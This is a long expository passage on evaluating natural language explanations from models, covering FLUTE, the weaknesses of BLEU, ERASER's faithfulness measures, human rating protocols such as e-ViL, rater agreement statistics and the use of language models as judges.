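The scale combines reasonableness and meaningfulness in one number. "John cannot put an elephant into the fridge" would get a 1 because it adds nothing. A false reason, such as "An elephant is smaller than a fridge", has no obvious score. It is grammatical, related to the statement and more than a negation, but it is not appropriate, so raters would have had to decide for themselves how to score it.

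### Reasons for figures of speech

FLUTE applies the e-SNLI format to sarcasm, similes, metaphors and idioms. The premise is a literal sentence, and the hypothesis is usually figurative. For example, the premise "He utterly decimated his tribe's most deeply held beliefs" contradicts the hypothesis that he absorbed the beliefs of his tribe. The stored explanation is that absorbing something means taking it in, whereas decimating it means destroying it.

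*FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of about 9,000 items. GPT-3 drafted an explanation for each item from its premise, hypothesis and label. Three experts then checked every draft and corrected the faulty ones, which made up 10% of the drafts for idioms and 40% of those for metaphors.

Their scoring rule gives a system credit for a correct label only if its explanation also scores above a threshold, such as 60 out of 100. The explanation's score is the average of BERTScore and BLEURT, two measures that use language models to compare a sentence with the reference more by meaning than by exact wording. With a threshold of 0, the rule is the same as ordinary label accuracy.

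Chakrabarty and colleagues trained two copies of the language model T5 to give a label and an explanation, one on e-SNLI and one on FLUTE, and tested both on 1,500 FLUTE items. For 50 items of each kind, three crowd workers judged whether each explanation justified the correct label, answering yes (100 points), weak yes (67), weak no (33) or no (0). In each cell below, the first figure is for the e-SNLI copy and the second is for the FLUTE copy.

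| Kind of item | Correct labels (%) | Correct labels with explanation above 60 (%) | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 60.6 / 91.6 | 2.4 / 56.2 | 34.2 / 85.3 |
| Simile | 61.2 / 62.8 | 3.6 / 30.4 | 43.6 / 84.9 |
| Metaphor | 81.8 / 73.3 | 11.6 / 23.7 | 55.3 / 80.2 |
| Idiom | 84.8 / 79.2 | 7.6 / 66.8 | 60.9 / 83.1 |

On metaphors and idioms, the copy trained on e-SNLI chose more correct labels than the other copy but ranked below it in the other two columns. Raters thought much less of its explanations, many of which followed a template. Given one sentence in which camp life energised a man and another in which it wilted him, it wrote "If the camp life energized him, then he is not wilted". It identified the conflict but didn't explain what either word means.

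The middle column overstates the difference, because a model that learned from FLUTE's explanations tends to write sentences that resemble them. The human ratings are better evidence because the raters did not compare the explanations with a reference. However, the raters' agreement was only moderate (an alpha of 0.45, where 0 is chance).

*Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (2024) introduced V-FLUTE, a successor to FLUTE in which the premise is an image and the hypothesis is a caption. Either may contain the figure of speech. As in FLUTE, the model has to give a label and an explanation. The dataset has no neutral items, on the grounds that a neutral explanation would do little more than describe the image.

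Most of the scores so far come from old models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5, so we can't use them either to predict how well a model from 2026 would do.

### Why counting shared words fails

Most early studies scored free-text explanations with BLEU, a measure that comes from machine translation. For a candidate sentence, let p₁ be the share of its words that also occur in a reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. Then

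BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a penalty below 1. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The reference explanation for the race dog is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Suppose one model writes the same sentence without the word "not". All 8 of its words occur in the reference, along with 6 of its 7 two-word sequences, 4 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The penalty for being one word short is a factor of 0.88, so the sentence scores 61, although it means the opposite of the reference. A second model writes "A dog in the middle of a race cannot also be at home in its yard." This reason is sensible but shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

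Averaging over many items and using several references make such extremes rarer but don't solve the problem. In e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues scored one human explanation for each test item against the other two and got a BLEU of 22.51. The network that chose a label first got 22.40 against the same two references. The scores were nearly equal, but only about a third of the network's explanations for correctly labelled items were correct, compared with more than 90% of the human ones.

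One ComVE team found in an experiment that a system that just repeats the nonsensical statement as the explanation would get a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place among the 17 systems. The system that actually came fourth scored 17.2 and had a human rating of 1.22. The system that people rated highest ranked eighth by BLEU.

Across all 17 systems, the rank correlation between BLEU and the ratings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.80. This mostly reflects the difference between systems that wrote usable sentences and systems that did not. Among the ten systems with the highest BLEU scores, the correlation is only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems. BLEU is therefore useful for identifying systems that fail badly, but it is little help in choosing between systems that work.

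Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, examined which automatic measures suit explanations, and Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced BLEU with the two meaning-based measures. Other researchers stopped scoring e-SNLI explanations automatically. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that papers instead pick 50 to 100 of the dataset's explanations at random and compare them with a system's output by hand. Comparing by hand is more trustworthy, but two systems can differ by several points on 50 items by chance, and another group may grade the same sentences differently.

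### ERASER and the scoring of highlights

Highlights avoid the problem of paraphrase, because the model and the person select from the same words. *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning; DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of highlights modelled on GLUE. It brings seven existing datasets into a common format, in which every item has a label and the words or sentences that a person marked as supporting it. Where the original marking was incomplete, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence for at least some test items. They report agreement between annotators for six of the datasets, with average kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 across them.

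The first two measures compare the model's highlights with the person's. Token F1 compares single words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that the person also marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the model also marked. IOU F1 compares whole passages. Two passages match if their intersection over union (IOU), the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either, is above 0.5. IOU F1 combines precision and recall based on these matches.

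Suppose a person marks "runs on the track" and "around his yard" in the race-dog item, and a model marks "on the track" and "yard". All four of the model's words are among the person's seven, so precision is 1, recall is 4/7, and token F1 is 2 × 1 × (4/7) / (1 + 4/7) = 0.73. IOU is 3/4 for the first pair of passages, which counts as a match, and 1/3 for the second, which does not. With one match out of two passages on each side, precision and recall are both 1/2, so IOU F1 is 0.5.

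Both scores measure plausibility, since they depend on what a person would have marked. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues erase words and observe the model's confidence. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the full input x, let r be the highlight, and let x∖r be the input without the highlight. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

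If the highlighted words produced the answer, removing them should lower the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same, so sufficiency should be close to zero. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after the erasure.

The "yard" model might have a confidence of 0.90 when that word is present and 0.35 when it is absent. Highlighting "yard" then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Highlighting "track" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, the worst possible scores for this model. The formulas therefore identify the word the model used without relying on human opinion about which word it should have used.

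These two scores do not detect padding. The highlight "track, yard" scores the same as "yard" alone, though it suggests to a reader that the model compared two places. Highlighting the entire input would also give perfect scores. ERASER limits padding by controlling the length of the highlight. When a method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues can take as many of the top words as people marked on average in that dataset. For their published results, they instead took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the scores. A drop in confidence may also be a reaction to the odd text left after words are removed, as with the NLI items that had lost their premises.

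The formulas also require the explanation to consist of words from the input, so that those words can be erased. An explanation such as "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" has no such words to erase, so researchers who want to test its faithfulness have to change the input in other ways.

DeYoung and colleagues tried several kinds of model. In one, a BERT model selects a highlight and a second BERT model chooses the answer from that highlight alone. The task score below is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 averaged over the labels for the other datasets. All scores run from 0 to 1.

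| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens | Task score | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
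| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| CoS-E | Which option answers an everyday question | 28 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | Whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis, or neither | 16 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This model's task score is nearly the same on the film reviews as on FEVER, but the overlap between the text it selects and the text people marked is a small fraction of what it is on FEVER. One likely cause is that the model selects whole sentences on most datasets, while people marked shorter passages in the reviews.

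A second design, by Lei and colleagues, can select any set of words. When trained with human highlights, it scored 0.92 on the labels of e-SNLI and 0.69 on token F1, which measures how closely its highlights overlap with those people marked. Without human highlights in training, its label score fell only slightly, to 0.90, but its token F1 fell to 0.38. In general, DeYoung and colleagues found no strong link between overlap and task performance.

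They regard both designs as faithful by construction because the part that answers sees only the highlight. This guarantees that the answering part used only the highlighted words, but it doesn't explain why the other part selected them.

Other models read the whole input, and a separate method scores the importance of each word. DeYoung and colleagues compared three such methods with random scores. Attention uses weights that the model calculates when it combines the words. The gradient method estimates how much a tiny change to each word would alter the output. LIME makes many copies of the input with words missing, records the model's answers, and fits a simple formula to them. These are the results for film reviews. "Agreement" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 if a method ranked all the words that people marked above all the others.

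| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

All four rows describe the same model giving the same answers. Attention best matches the words people marked, but LIME does best on both tests of faithfulness, so scoring only overlap would favor the less faithful method. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On e-SNLI, LIME led on all three measures.

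### How good are the references?

Every overlap score assumes that the stored explanation is a good standard. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, from Northeastern University, points out that human explanations can be subjective and builds on a more objective criterion. Under this criterion, an explanation is good if it improves a model's performance on the task and bad if it makes performance worse.

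The reference explanations do well by that criterion. On CoS-E, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 89.8% when it had the human explanation for every question in both training and testing. On FLUTE, a model's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.6% with the stored explanations. With explanations written by T5, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

An explanation can also help a model by giving away the answer. The CoS-E workers knew the correct option when they wrote, and 58% of their explanations contain it. Rajani and colleagues gave BERT only the explanation and the options, without the question, and it still scored 84.5%. People guessing from the same information scored 52%. BERT had trained on thousands of these explanations and the people had not, so it may have learned how workers tend to phrase a sentence about the correct option. Some of the gap could also come from people guessing carelessly. In either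 case, higher accuracy does not establish that an explanation contains a reason.

Human highlights can also fail ERASER's own test of sufficiency. When Rajani and colleagues trained and tested BERT on only the words that people had highlighted in each CoS-E question, its accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.8% on the full questions. Adding the highlighted words to the full question raised accuracy to 70.0%. People evidently mark words to direct a reader's attention within a sentence, and assume the reader can still see the rest. A model whose highlights were strictly sufficient would have to mark more words than people do, which would lower its token F1.

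References also tie every item to one label. In e-SNLI, a worker who disagreed with the label still had to defend it, so the dataset contains no human arguments for any other answer. In one test item, the question is whether a person who is standing and facing a camera is posing for a picture, and the reference label is entailment. One network that Camburu and colleagues trained answered "neutral" and explained that standing and facing a camera are not enough to conclude that someone is posing. Many careful readers would accept that explanation, but scoring against the reference counts the label as wrong and gives the explanation no credit.

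## What people say when they rate explanations

Researchers can also show a model's explanation to people and ask how good it is. This avoids the main weakness of reference explanations, because a rater can accept a sensible reason that differs from the stored one. Ratings still measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The results depend on how researchers choose the items, word the question and combine the answers.

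### How a rating study works

Kayser and colleagues (2021) set out a detailed protocol in *e-ViL*, a benchmark of explanations for questions and statements about images. Earlier studies in this area had all followed different rules, so nobody could compare their results. For each model and dataset, the procedure is:

1. The researchers shuffle the test items and take the first 300 that the model answered correctly.
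2. A crowd worker sees an image and a question and picks one of three answers. If the worker picks a wrong one, the researchers ignore that worker's ratings for the item.
3. The worker then sees two explanations of the correct answer. One is the model's and the other is the stored human one, but the worker doesn't know which is which.
4. For each explanation, the worker says whether it justifies the answer, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no", and ticks any faults on a short list.
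5. Three workers rate each item, and the researchers average their ratings.

The stored explanation in step 3 helps workers rate consistently. A mediocre explanation can look good after several bad ones, so workers see human-written explanations alongside every model's. Rating one model on one dataset cost between $108 and $117.

The first step is more debatable. Kayser and colleagues assume, as earlier researchers had, that an explanation of a wrong answer is always wrong. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, object that leaving out the items a model gets wrong may make its explanations look better than they are. But including them is also a problem, because raters in pilot studies who disagreed with the model's answer tended to mark down its explanation too.

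Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3 the correct label for every item and had it explain that label. This allows a representative sample, but the model is no longer explaining its own answer. GPT-3 wrote competitive explanations even for items that it labelled incorrectly when it had to choose the label itself. On those items, it was much like the fluent writer attached to the "yard" classifier, which justifies whatever label it receives.

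### The e-ViL score in numbers

To turn the ratings into a score, Kayser and colleagues count "yes" as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. One of their datasets is VQA-X, which contains questions about photographs. Its human-written explanations received 66.3% "yes", 25.1% "weak yes", 4.5% "weak no" and 4.1% "no", so their score out of 100 is

66.3 × 1 + 25.1 × 2/3 + 4.5 × 1/3 + 4.1 × 0 = 84.5.

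A model that explained as well as the people who wrote the dataset would therefore score about 85, not 100.

The overall score is this rating multiplied by the model's accuracy on the task. For e-UG, the strongest of the four models, it is 0.805 × 71.5 = 57.6. The result is the same as giving zero to every explanation of a wrong answer and then averaging over all the items. It prevents a model from ranking high by explaining a few answers well and getting most of the others wrong. These are the scores on VQA-X:

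| Model | Accuracy (%) | Explanation rating | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |

RVT has the second-best explanations but comes last overall, because it gets fewer answers right. The last column therefore ranks these three models wrongly on explanation quality. In an extreme case, a model that is always right but whose explanations average 50 would tie with one that is right half the time and explains those answers perfectly.

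The product also doesn't show what is wrong with the explanations. Across all three datasets, workers marked 15.9% of e-UG's explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 25.0% of PJ-X's. The gap was much smaller for explanations that failed to justify the answer, at 25.0% for e-UG and 26.4% for PJ-X.

RVT's ratings need particular caution. The model receives only a list of the objects in the image. When Kayser and colleagues trained its language model on the questions and answers alone, its explanations got nearly the same automatic scores as RVT's. They suspect that RVT mostly learned which explanations usually go with which answers. They give the answer "surfing" as an example. Raters will usually accept a sentence about someone on a surfboard, unless the picture shows something else, such as a surfing dog.

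### How the rule for combining ratings changes the score

Other studies combine the ratings differently. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, had five crowd workers rate each of 100 explanations per dataset and counted an explanation as correct if most of them accepted it. Wiegreffe and colleagues used three raters and reported, among other results, the share of explanations that all three accepted.

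These rules can give very different scores for the same explanations. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of accepting any explanation, independently of the others. The average score is then 80. A majority of five raters will accept an explanation 94% of the time, and all three raters in a group of three will accept it 51% of the time. Scores of 94 in one study and 51 in another could therefore reflect equally good explanations.

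Averages can also hide disagreement between raters. If three raters all find an explanation passable and answer "weak yes", its average score is 2/3. The average is the same if two answer "yes" and the third answers "no" because they think it fails completely.

### What the questions ask

The wording of the question determines whether a study measures reasonableness, meaningfulness or a mixture of the two. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked raters separately whether an explanation was correct and whether it included the necessary common-sense knowledge. The table paraphrases the questions from their study and four others.

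| Study | Closest to reasonableness | Closest to meaningfulness | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narang and colleagues | Does the explanation support the label? | No question | Yes or no |
| Kayser and colleagues | Does it justify the answer, given the image and the question? | No separate question, but the instructions say that a restatement is not valid | Yes, weak yes, weak no, no |
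| *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* | Which of two explanations is more reasonable and in line with common sense? | Which adds more new information that helps to explain the statement? | Win, tie, lose |
| Schuff and colleagues | Is it correct? | Does it include the common-sense knowledge needed? | Yes or no, with "no need" as a third option for the knowledge question |
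| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Does it support the label? Is it factual? | Does it introduce new information? | Mostly yes or no |

A restatement such as "The dog is not running around his yard" could pass the first question in the table, because it is true and agrees with the label. Kayser and colleagues prevented this through their instructions, and the ComVE organisers did so by giving restatements a low score.

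The closest match to reasonableness and meaningfulness as a pair of scales comes from *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, which calls them reasonability and informativeness. The task is ComVE's third, explaining why a statement makes no sense. The researchers built a system that looks up related concepts in a database of everyday knowledge before it writes, and compared it with GPT-2 and three weaker models. Besides these two qualities, the five annotators judged the 100 pairs for fluency, meaning grammar and readability. These are the results against GPT-2, with the kappa for each scale:

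| Scale | New system better | Tie | GPT-2 better | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.245 |
| Reasonability | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.429 |
| Informativeness | 34% | 51% | 15% | 0.433 |

People agreed least about fluency. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2 already writing fluently, which leaves annotators little to base a preference on.

One of the statements is "He eats his chips with toothpaste." GPT-2's explanation was that toothpaste is not edible, and the new system's was that toothpaste is used to clean teeth. The researchers present the second as more informative because it includes the purpose of toothpaste. But the first gives a more direct reason not to eat it, and a rater could fairly prefer it on both scales.

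This kind of comparison also doesn't show whether either explanation is good. A majority of raters preferred GPT-2's explanation in 26 of the 100 pairs, and in seven of those the new system had written about something unrelated. For example, when asked why the simplest carbohydrates are not amino acids, the new system replied that alkaloids are not found in bread.

Some researchers ask raters only for an overall verdict, which is cheaper. To test how much such a verdict covers, Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters judge six specific qualities and then say whether the explanation was acceptable. The rank correlation with acceptability was 0.31 for grammar, 0.25 for generality, 0.22 for support for the label, 0.17 for factual accuracy and 0.05 for new information. An overall verdict is therefore almost no guide to whether an explanation adds new information, and researchers who want to measure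 that have to ask about it directly.

### When people prefer the model's explanation

Narang and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, to write a label followed by an explanation. Crowd workers judged the model's explanations and those stored in the datasets by the same procedure. The figures below are the shares of explanations that a majority of raters accepted. For the last two datasets, the explanations are highlights.

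| Dataset | Model | Stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 30% | 16% |
| Movie Reviews | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 50% | 51% |

Narang and colleagues were too generous in concluding that their model explained these items at a human or superhuman level. On CoS-E, raters rejected most of the model's explanations, and the model came out ahead only because the dataset's own explanations were even worse. For example, one question is what a little girl thinks boys have, the answer is "cooties", and the dataset's explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". On e-SNLI, the model's 12-point lead has a standard error of about five points (√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.051), so the lead is probably real but could be small. Narang and colleagues also warn that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, and their question to raters would not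 detect this.

Wiegreffe and colleagues directly compared stored explanations with ones written by GPT-3. For each of 250 items per dataset, three raters saw the item, its correct label and both explanations, and said which explanation they preferred. GPT-3 had no special training for the task, but its prompt included 8 to 24 examples of explained items. In one version of the experiment, these examples came from the dataset. In the other, the researchers wrote them. Each cell shows the share of preferences for the stored explanation, then the share for GPT-3's, and the remainder are ties.

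| Dataset | GPT-3 saw stored examples | GPT-3 saw researchers' examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 20.3% / 44.8% | 7.2% / 78.9% |
| ECQA | 52.7% / 34.4% | 44.5% / 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 63.6% / 24.8% | 49.6% / 40.7% |

With better examples, which researchers wrote carefully, GPT-3 did at least as well as the crowd workers more than half the time on all three datasets. It had matched the crowd workers less often when it copied their style. The result shows that GPT-3 could equal the explanations in these datasets, but not that it could equal a person who is trying hard to explain.

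In one e-SNLI item, a man with an oven mitt is about to cook meat, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking something to eat. The explanation in the dataset is that meat is a food and that an oven mitt implies hot utensils. GPT-3 wrote, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of the three raters preferred GPT-3's sentence, which is shorter and omits the irrelevant remark about the mitt.

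When raters judged each quality separately, GPT-3 did well on grammar, generality and factual accuracy. It did less well on the two qualities that matter most in an explanation, giving new information and supporting the label. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average for new information was 0.1 on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI. Its average for supporting the label was 0.5 on the everyday questions but −0.1 on NLI, so raters said "no" slightly more often than "yes" on NLI.

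All three raters accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the everyday questions and 31.5% for NLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each item, with some randomness in word choice. These were worse on average, but the share of items with at least one unanimously acceptable explanation rose to 79.5% for the everyday questions and 51.2% for NLI. GPT-3 could often write a good explanation but could not pick it out from its other attempts, so the researchers trained a second model on the ratings to do that.

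### Ratings against automatic scores

Schuff and colleagues tested whether the systems with the highest automatic scores also please people most, as they should if the scores are a good substitute for ratings. They compared seven systems on e-SNLI, with BLEU scores from 18.8 to 29.0. The T5 model from *WT5?!* scored highest. The researchers chose 100 pairs of sentences, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. For each pair, they collected five ratings of each system's output and five of the human-written explanation, which made 4,000 ratings for each of four questions. Besides the two questions in the table above, raters said whether the label was correct and whether the explanation was grammatical.

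People hardly distinguished between the systems. Their ratings differed significantly only on whether the explanation was correct, where one combined system beat two of the weaker ones. The T5 model was not significantly better than any other system on any question. The human-written explanations did not differ significantly from any system's, and they ranked in the lower half on all four questions. Schuff and colleagues call the gap between automatic scores and human ratings alarming and suspect that e-SNLI can no longer separate good systems.

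Another possible reason is that the raters did not look closely. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because workers had finished in under five minutes. For a pair about an accordion player and a mime, one of the weaker systems wrote "a man can not be playing and a mime at the same time". The T5 model made the same point in a grammatical sentence that named both activities in full. If these sentences are typical, careful raters should have noticed the difference in grammar, yet no two systems differed significantly in their grammar ratings. Careless answers make all systems look alike, so the study is better evidence that BLEU is a poor guide to what crowd workers will say than that the systems are equally good.

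Kayser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about automatic scores by looking at individual explanations. They compared ten measures with human ratings of 3,566 machine-written explanations. The best measure, BERTScore, had a rank correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, and the standard version of BLEU had 0.216. The measures matched the ratings much more closely on VQA-X, where explanations are simple, than on a dataset of film scenes, where explanations involve guesses about what people think and want. On the film scenes, BERTScore's correlation was 0.138 and BLEU's was close to zero.

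### Explaining jokes

Human explanations did much better against a newer model when the task was harder and the writer took more care. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest. In one cartoon the coffee mugs are enormous, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To explain the joke, a model has to notice the mugs' size and work out that filling one would take a whole cow's worth of milk.

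The benchmark's three tasks require a model to pick the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options, tell a finalist from an ordinary entry, and explain why a caption is funny. The researchers tried to collect explanations from crowd workers, but the results were not good enough, so one of the researchers wrote 651 explanations, averaging 60 words each, as if to a friend who didn't get the joke.

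Three raters compared each pair of unlabelled explanations of the same joke, and the majority decided which was better. A model passes if raters show no preference for the human explanation, but they preferred it to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of cases. This was even though GPT-4 had five worked examples and a written description of each cartoon, so it did not have to interpret the drawing. GPT-4 matched captions to cartoons with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing and 94.0% for people who saw the drawings. Like the systems in ComVE, it came closer to human performance at choosing than at explaining.

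Hessel and colleagues also tested whether raters respond to an explanation's content. They compared two copies of T5, one that read a description of the cartoon and one that read only the caption. Raters preferred the explanation from the copy with the description in 84.7% of cases. Evidently they could tell an explanation based on the picture from a guess, though Schuff and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise.

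The newest model rated in any of these studies is the May 2023 version of GPT-4. The results are therefore not a reliable guide to how people would rate a model from 2026, and raters may no longer prefer the human explanation of a joke. Two of the findings may still hold. GPT-3 already scored close to the maximum for grammar and factual accuracy in 2021, so those scales leave little room to separate newer models. A persuasive explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, as Sun warns in 2026.

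### Judging advice instead of answers

All of these studies keep the label and ask people to judge the reason for it. *TuringAdvice* (2020) proposes dropping the label. It argues that when people use language in daily life, for example to advise a friend or teach an idea, they have a loose goal, and there is rarely one correct answer to compare with. In its test, a model writes advice for a situation that someone recently described on Reddit, and people judge whether the advice is useful.

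The situations come from the two weeks before a model enters the test, which makes it hard for the model to succeed by repeating answers from its training data, a danger with fixed benchmarks. But models tested in different months face different situations, so a higher score might only mean that people had easier problems that month.

Advice such as "Talk to your sister before the wedding" may be very useful without an explanation, and a model could learn which advice people like without being able to say why it is good. The proposal is relevant here because it treats human judgement as the thing to measure, whereas GLUE uses it to produce stored answers. Checking whether people are right to find advice or an explanation useful requires a separate test of what they do with it.

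### Why raters disagree

Agreement between raters is usually modest. In the head-to-head comparisons by Wiegreffe and colleagues, alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. To interpret such figures it helps to know how researchers calculate them. Let P be the share of pairs of ratings of the same explanation that agree, and let Pₑ be the share that would agree if the raters gave the same overall proportion of each answer but at random. Then

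kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − D/Dₑ, where D is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also count "yes" versus "weak yes" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" versus "no".

Both measures depend on how common each answer is. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of explanations. If half of all answers are "yes", chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If 85% are "yes", chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and kappa is 0.055 / 0.255 = 0.22. Kappa can therefore fall as models improve and raters accept most explanations, even if the raters are just as careful.

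Some disagreement is plain error. People click through tasks quickly to earn more, so Schuff and colleagues discarded fast responses. Narang and colleagues put a question with a known answer into each batch of ten and collected the whole batch again if the worker answered it incorrectly.

Other disagreement is legitimate. Kayser and colleagues had three members of their team label 100 pairs of images and statements, and all three agreed on only 54. They disagreed about whether a face looked sad, whether a sign was ugly and how many people make a place crowded. In 18 cases their label differed from the crowd workers' label, and they attributed 12 of these to real ambiguity and 6 to mistakes by the workers. That split is only a rough guide, because they were judging their own disagreement with the workers. These results also concern labels rather than explanations, but people who disagree about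 whether a woman looks sad are unlikely to agree on whether "she is frowning" justifies the answer.

In the second step of the e-ViL procedure, researchers ignore everyone who picks a different answer from the stored one. This removes careless workers, but also people who read the image in another defensible way. The remaining raters agree more, partly because the study has excluded those who would object.

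Taste matters even more for jokes. Three people who knew the *New Yorker* project tried to pick the editors' finalist from two captions and succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They succeeded 83.7% of the time when the target was the caption that readers had rated highly, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain their lower score on the editors' choices.

The right response to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If people hold different views, adding raters only measures the split more precisely, and the split is worth reporting. If two laypeople accept a flawed medical explanation and a doctor rejects it, a majority vote counts the explanation as good.

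## Whether language models can replace human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried using a large language model (LLM) as the rater. This LLM judge receives the item, the explanation and written instructions, and returns a score. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) paid trained research assistants $450 for 30 hours of work to rate 300 explanations, with three people rating each one. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, rated each explanation three times in a total of two hours, for $2. Huang and colleagues had first tried cheaper crowd workers, but agreement among them was too low, with an alpha of 0.139 compared with 0.721 for the assistants.

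Researchers also hoped that a model judge would be more repeatable than a panel of people, but the advantage is smaller than it sounds. ChatGPT's three sets of ratings had an alpha of 0.743, only slightly higher than the agreement between the assistants. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) ran 14 judges five times each with a little randomness in their output. Three judges repeated their ratings exactly in more than 70% of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half. Turning off the randomness makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate.

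### The right order and the wrong level

To check a language model judge, researchers have people rate the same explanations. They then compare how closely the model's ratings match the people's with how closely the people's ratings match each other's. If people agree only moderately, a model whose ratings match theirs moderately well may be as good as another human rater.

A judge can put explanations in exactly the right order and still score all of them too high. Suppose people and a judge rate the four race-dog explanations from 1 to 5:

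| Explanation | People's average | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog is brown (false) | 1 | 2 |
| The dog is not running around his yard (restatement) | 2 | 3 |
| A dog in a race cannot also be at home | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| A race track is not usually in a yard | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of explanations and d is the difference between the two ranks of each one. Every d here is 0, so the correlation is 1. But if researchers accept explanations that score at least 3, they would accept two of the four using people's scores and three using the judge's, including the restatement. Alpha compares the scores themselves instead of their order, and is 0.74. Researchers could safely use this judge to pick the best explanation, but not to decide how many are good enough.

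Subtracting 1 from every score would correct this judge, but real errors are less regular. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's on a 7-point scale. GPT-5.4's ratings were 0.255 points higher on average, but the average absolute difference was 0.866 points, so subtracting 0.255 would leave most of the error. In the study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT's ratings were mostly lower than people's, even though the two correlated well.

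### Replacing one rater, replacing all of them, or adding a vote

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed check of language models as judges of everyday reasoning. It contains 3,500 explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA and to a version of COPA in which every question is paired with one that has the opposite answer. People wrote 2,000 of the explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000. The other 500 are human explanations that GPT-3.5 rewrote to improve only their fluency. These rewrites make it harder for a judge to succeed by assuming that well-written explanations are also good in other ways.

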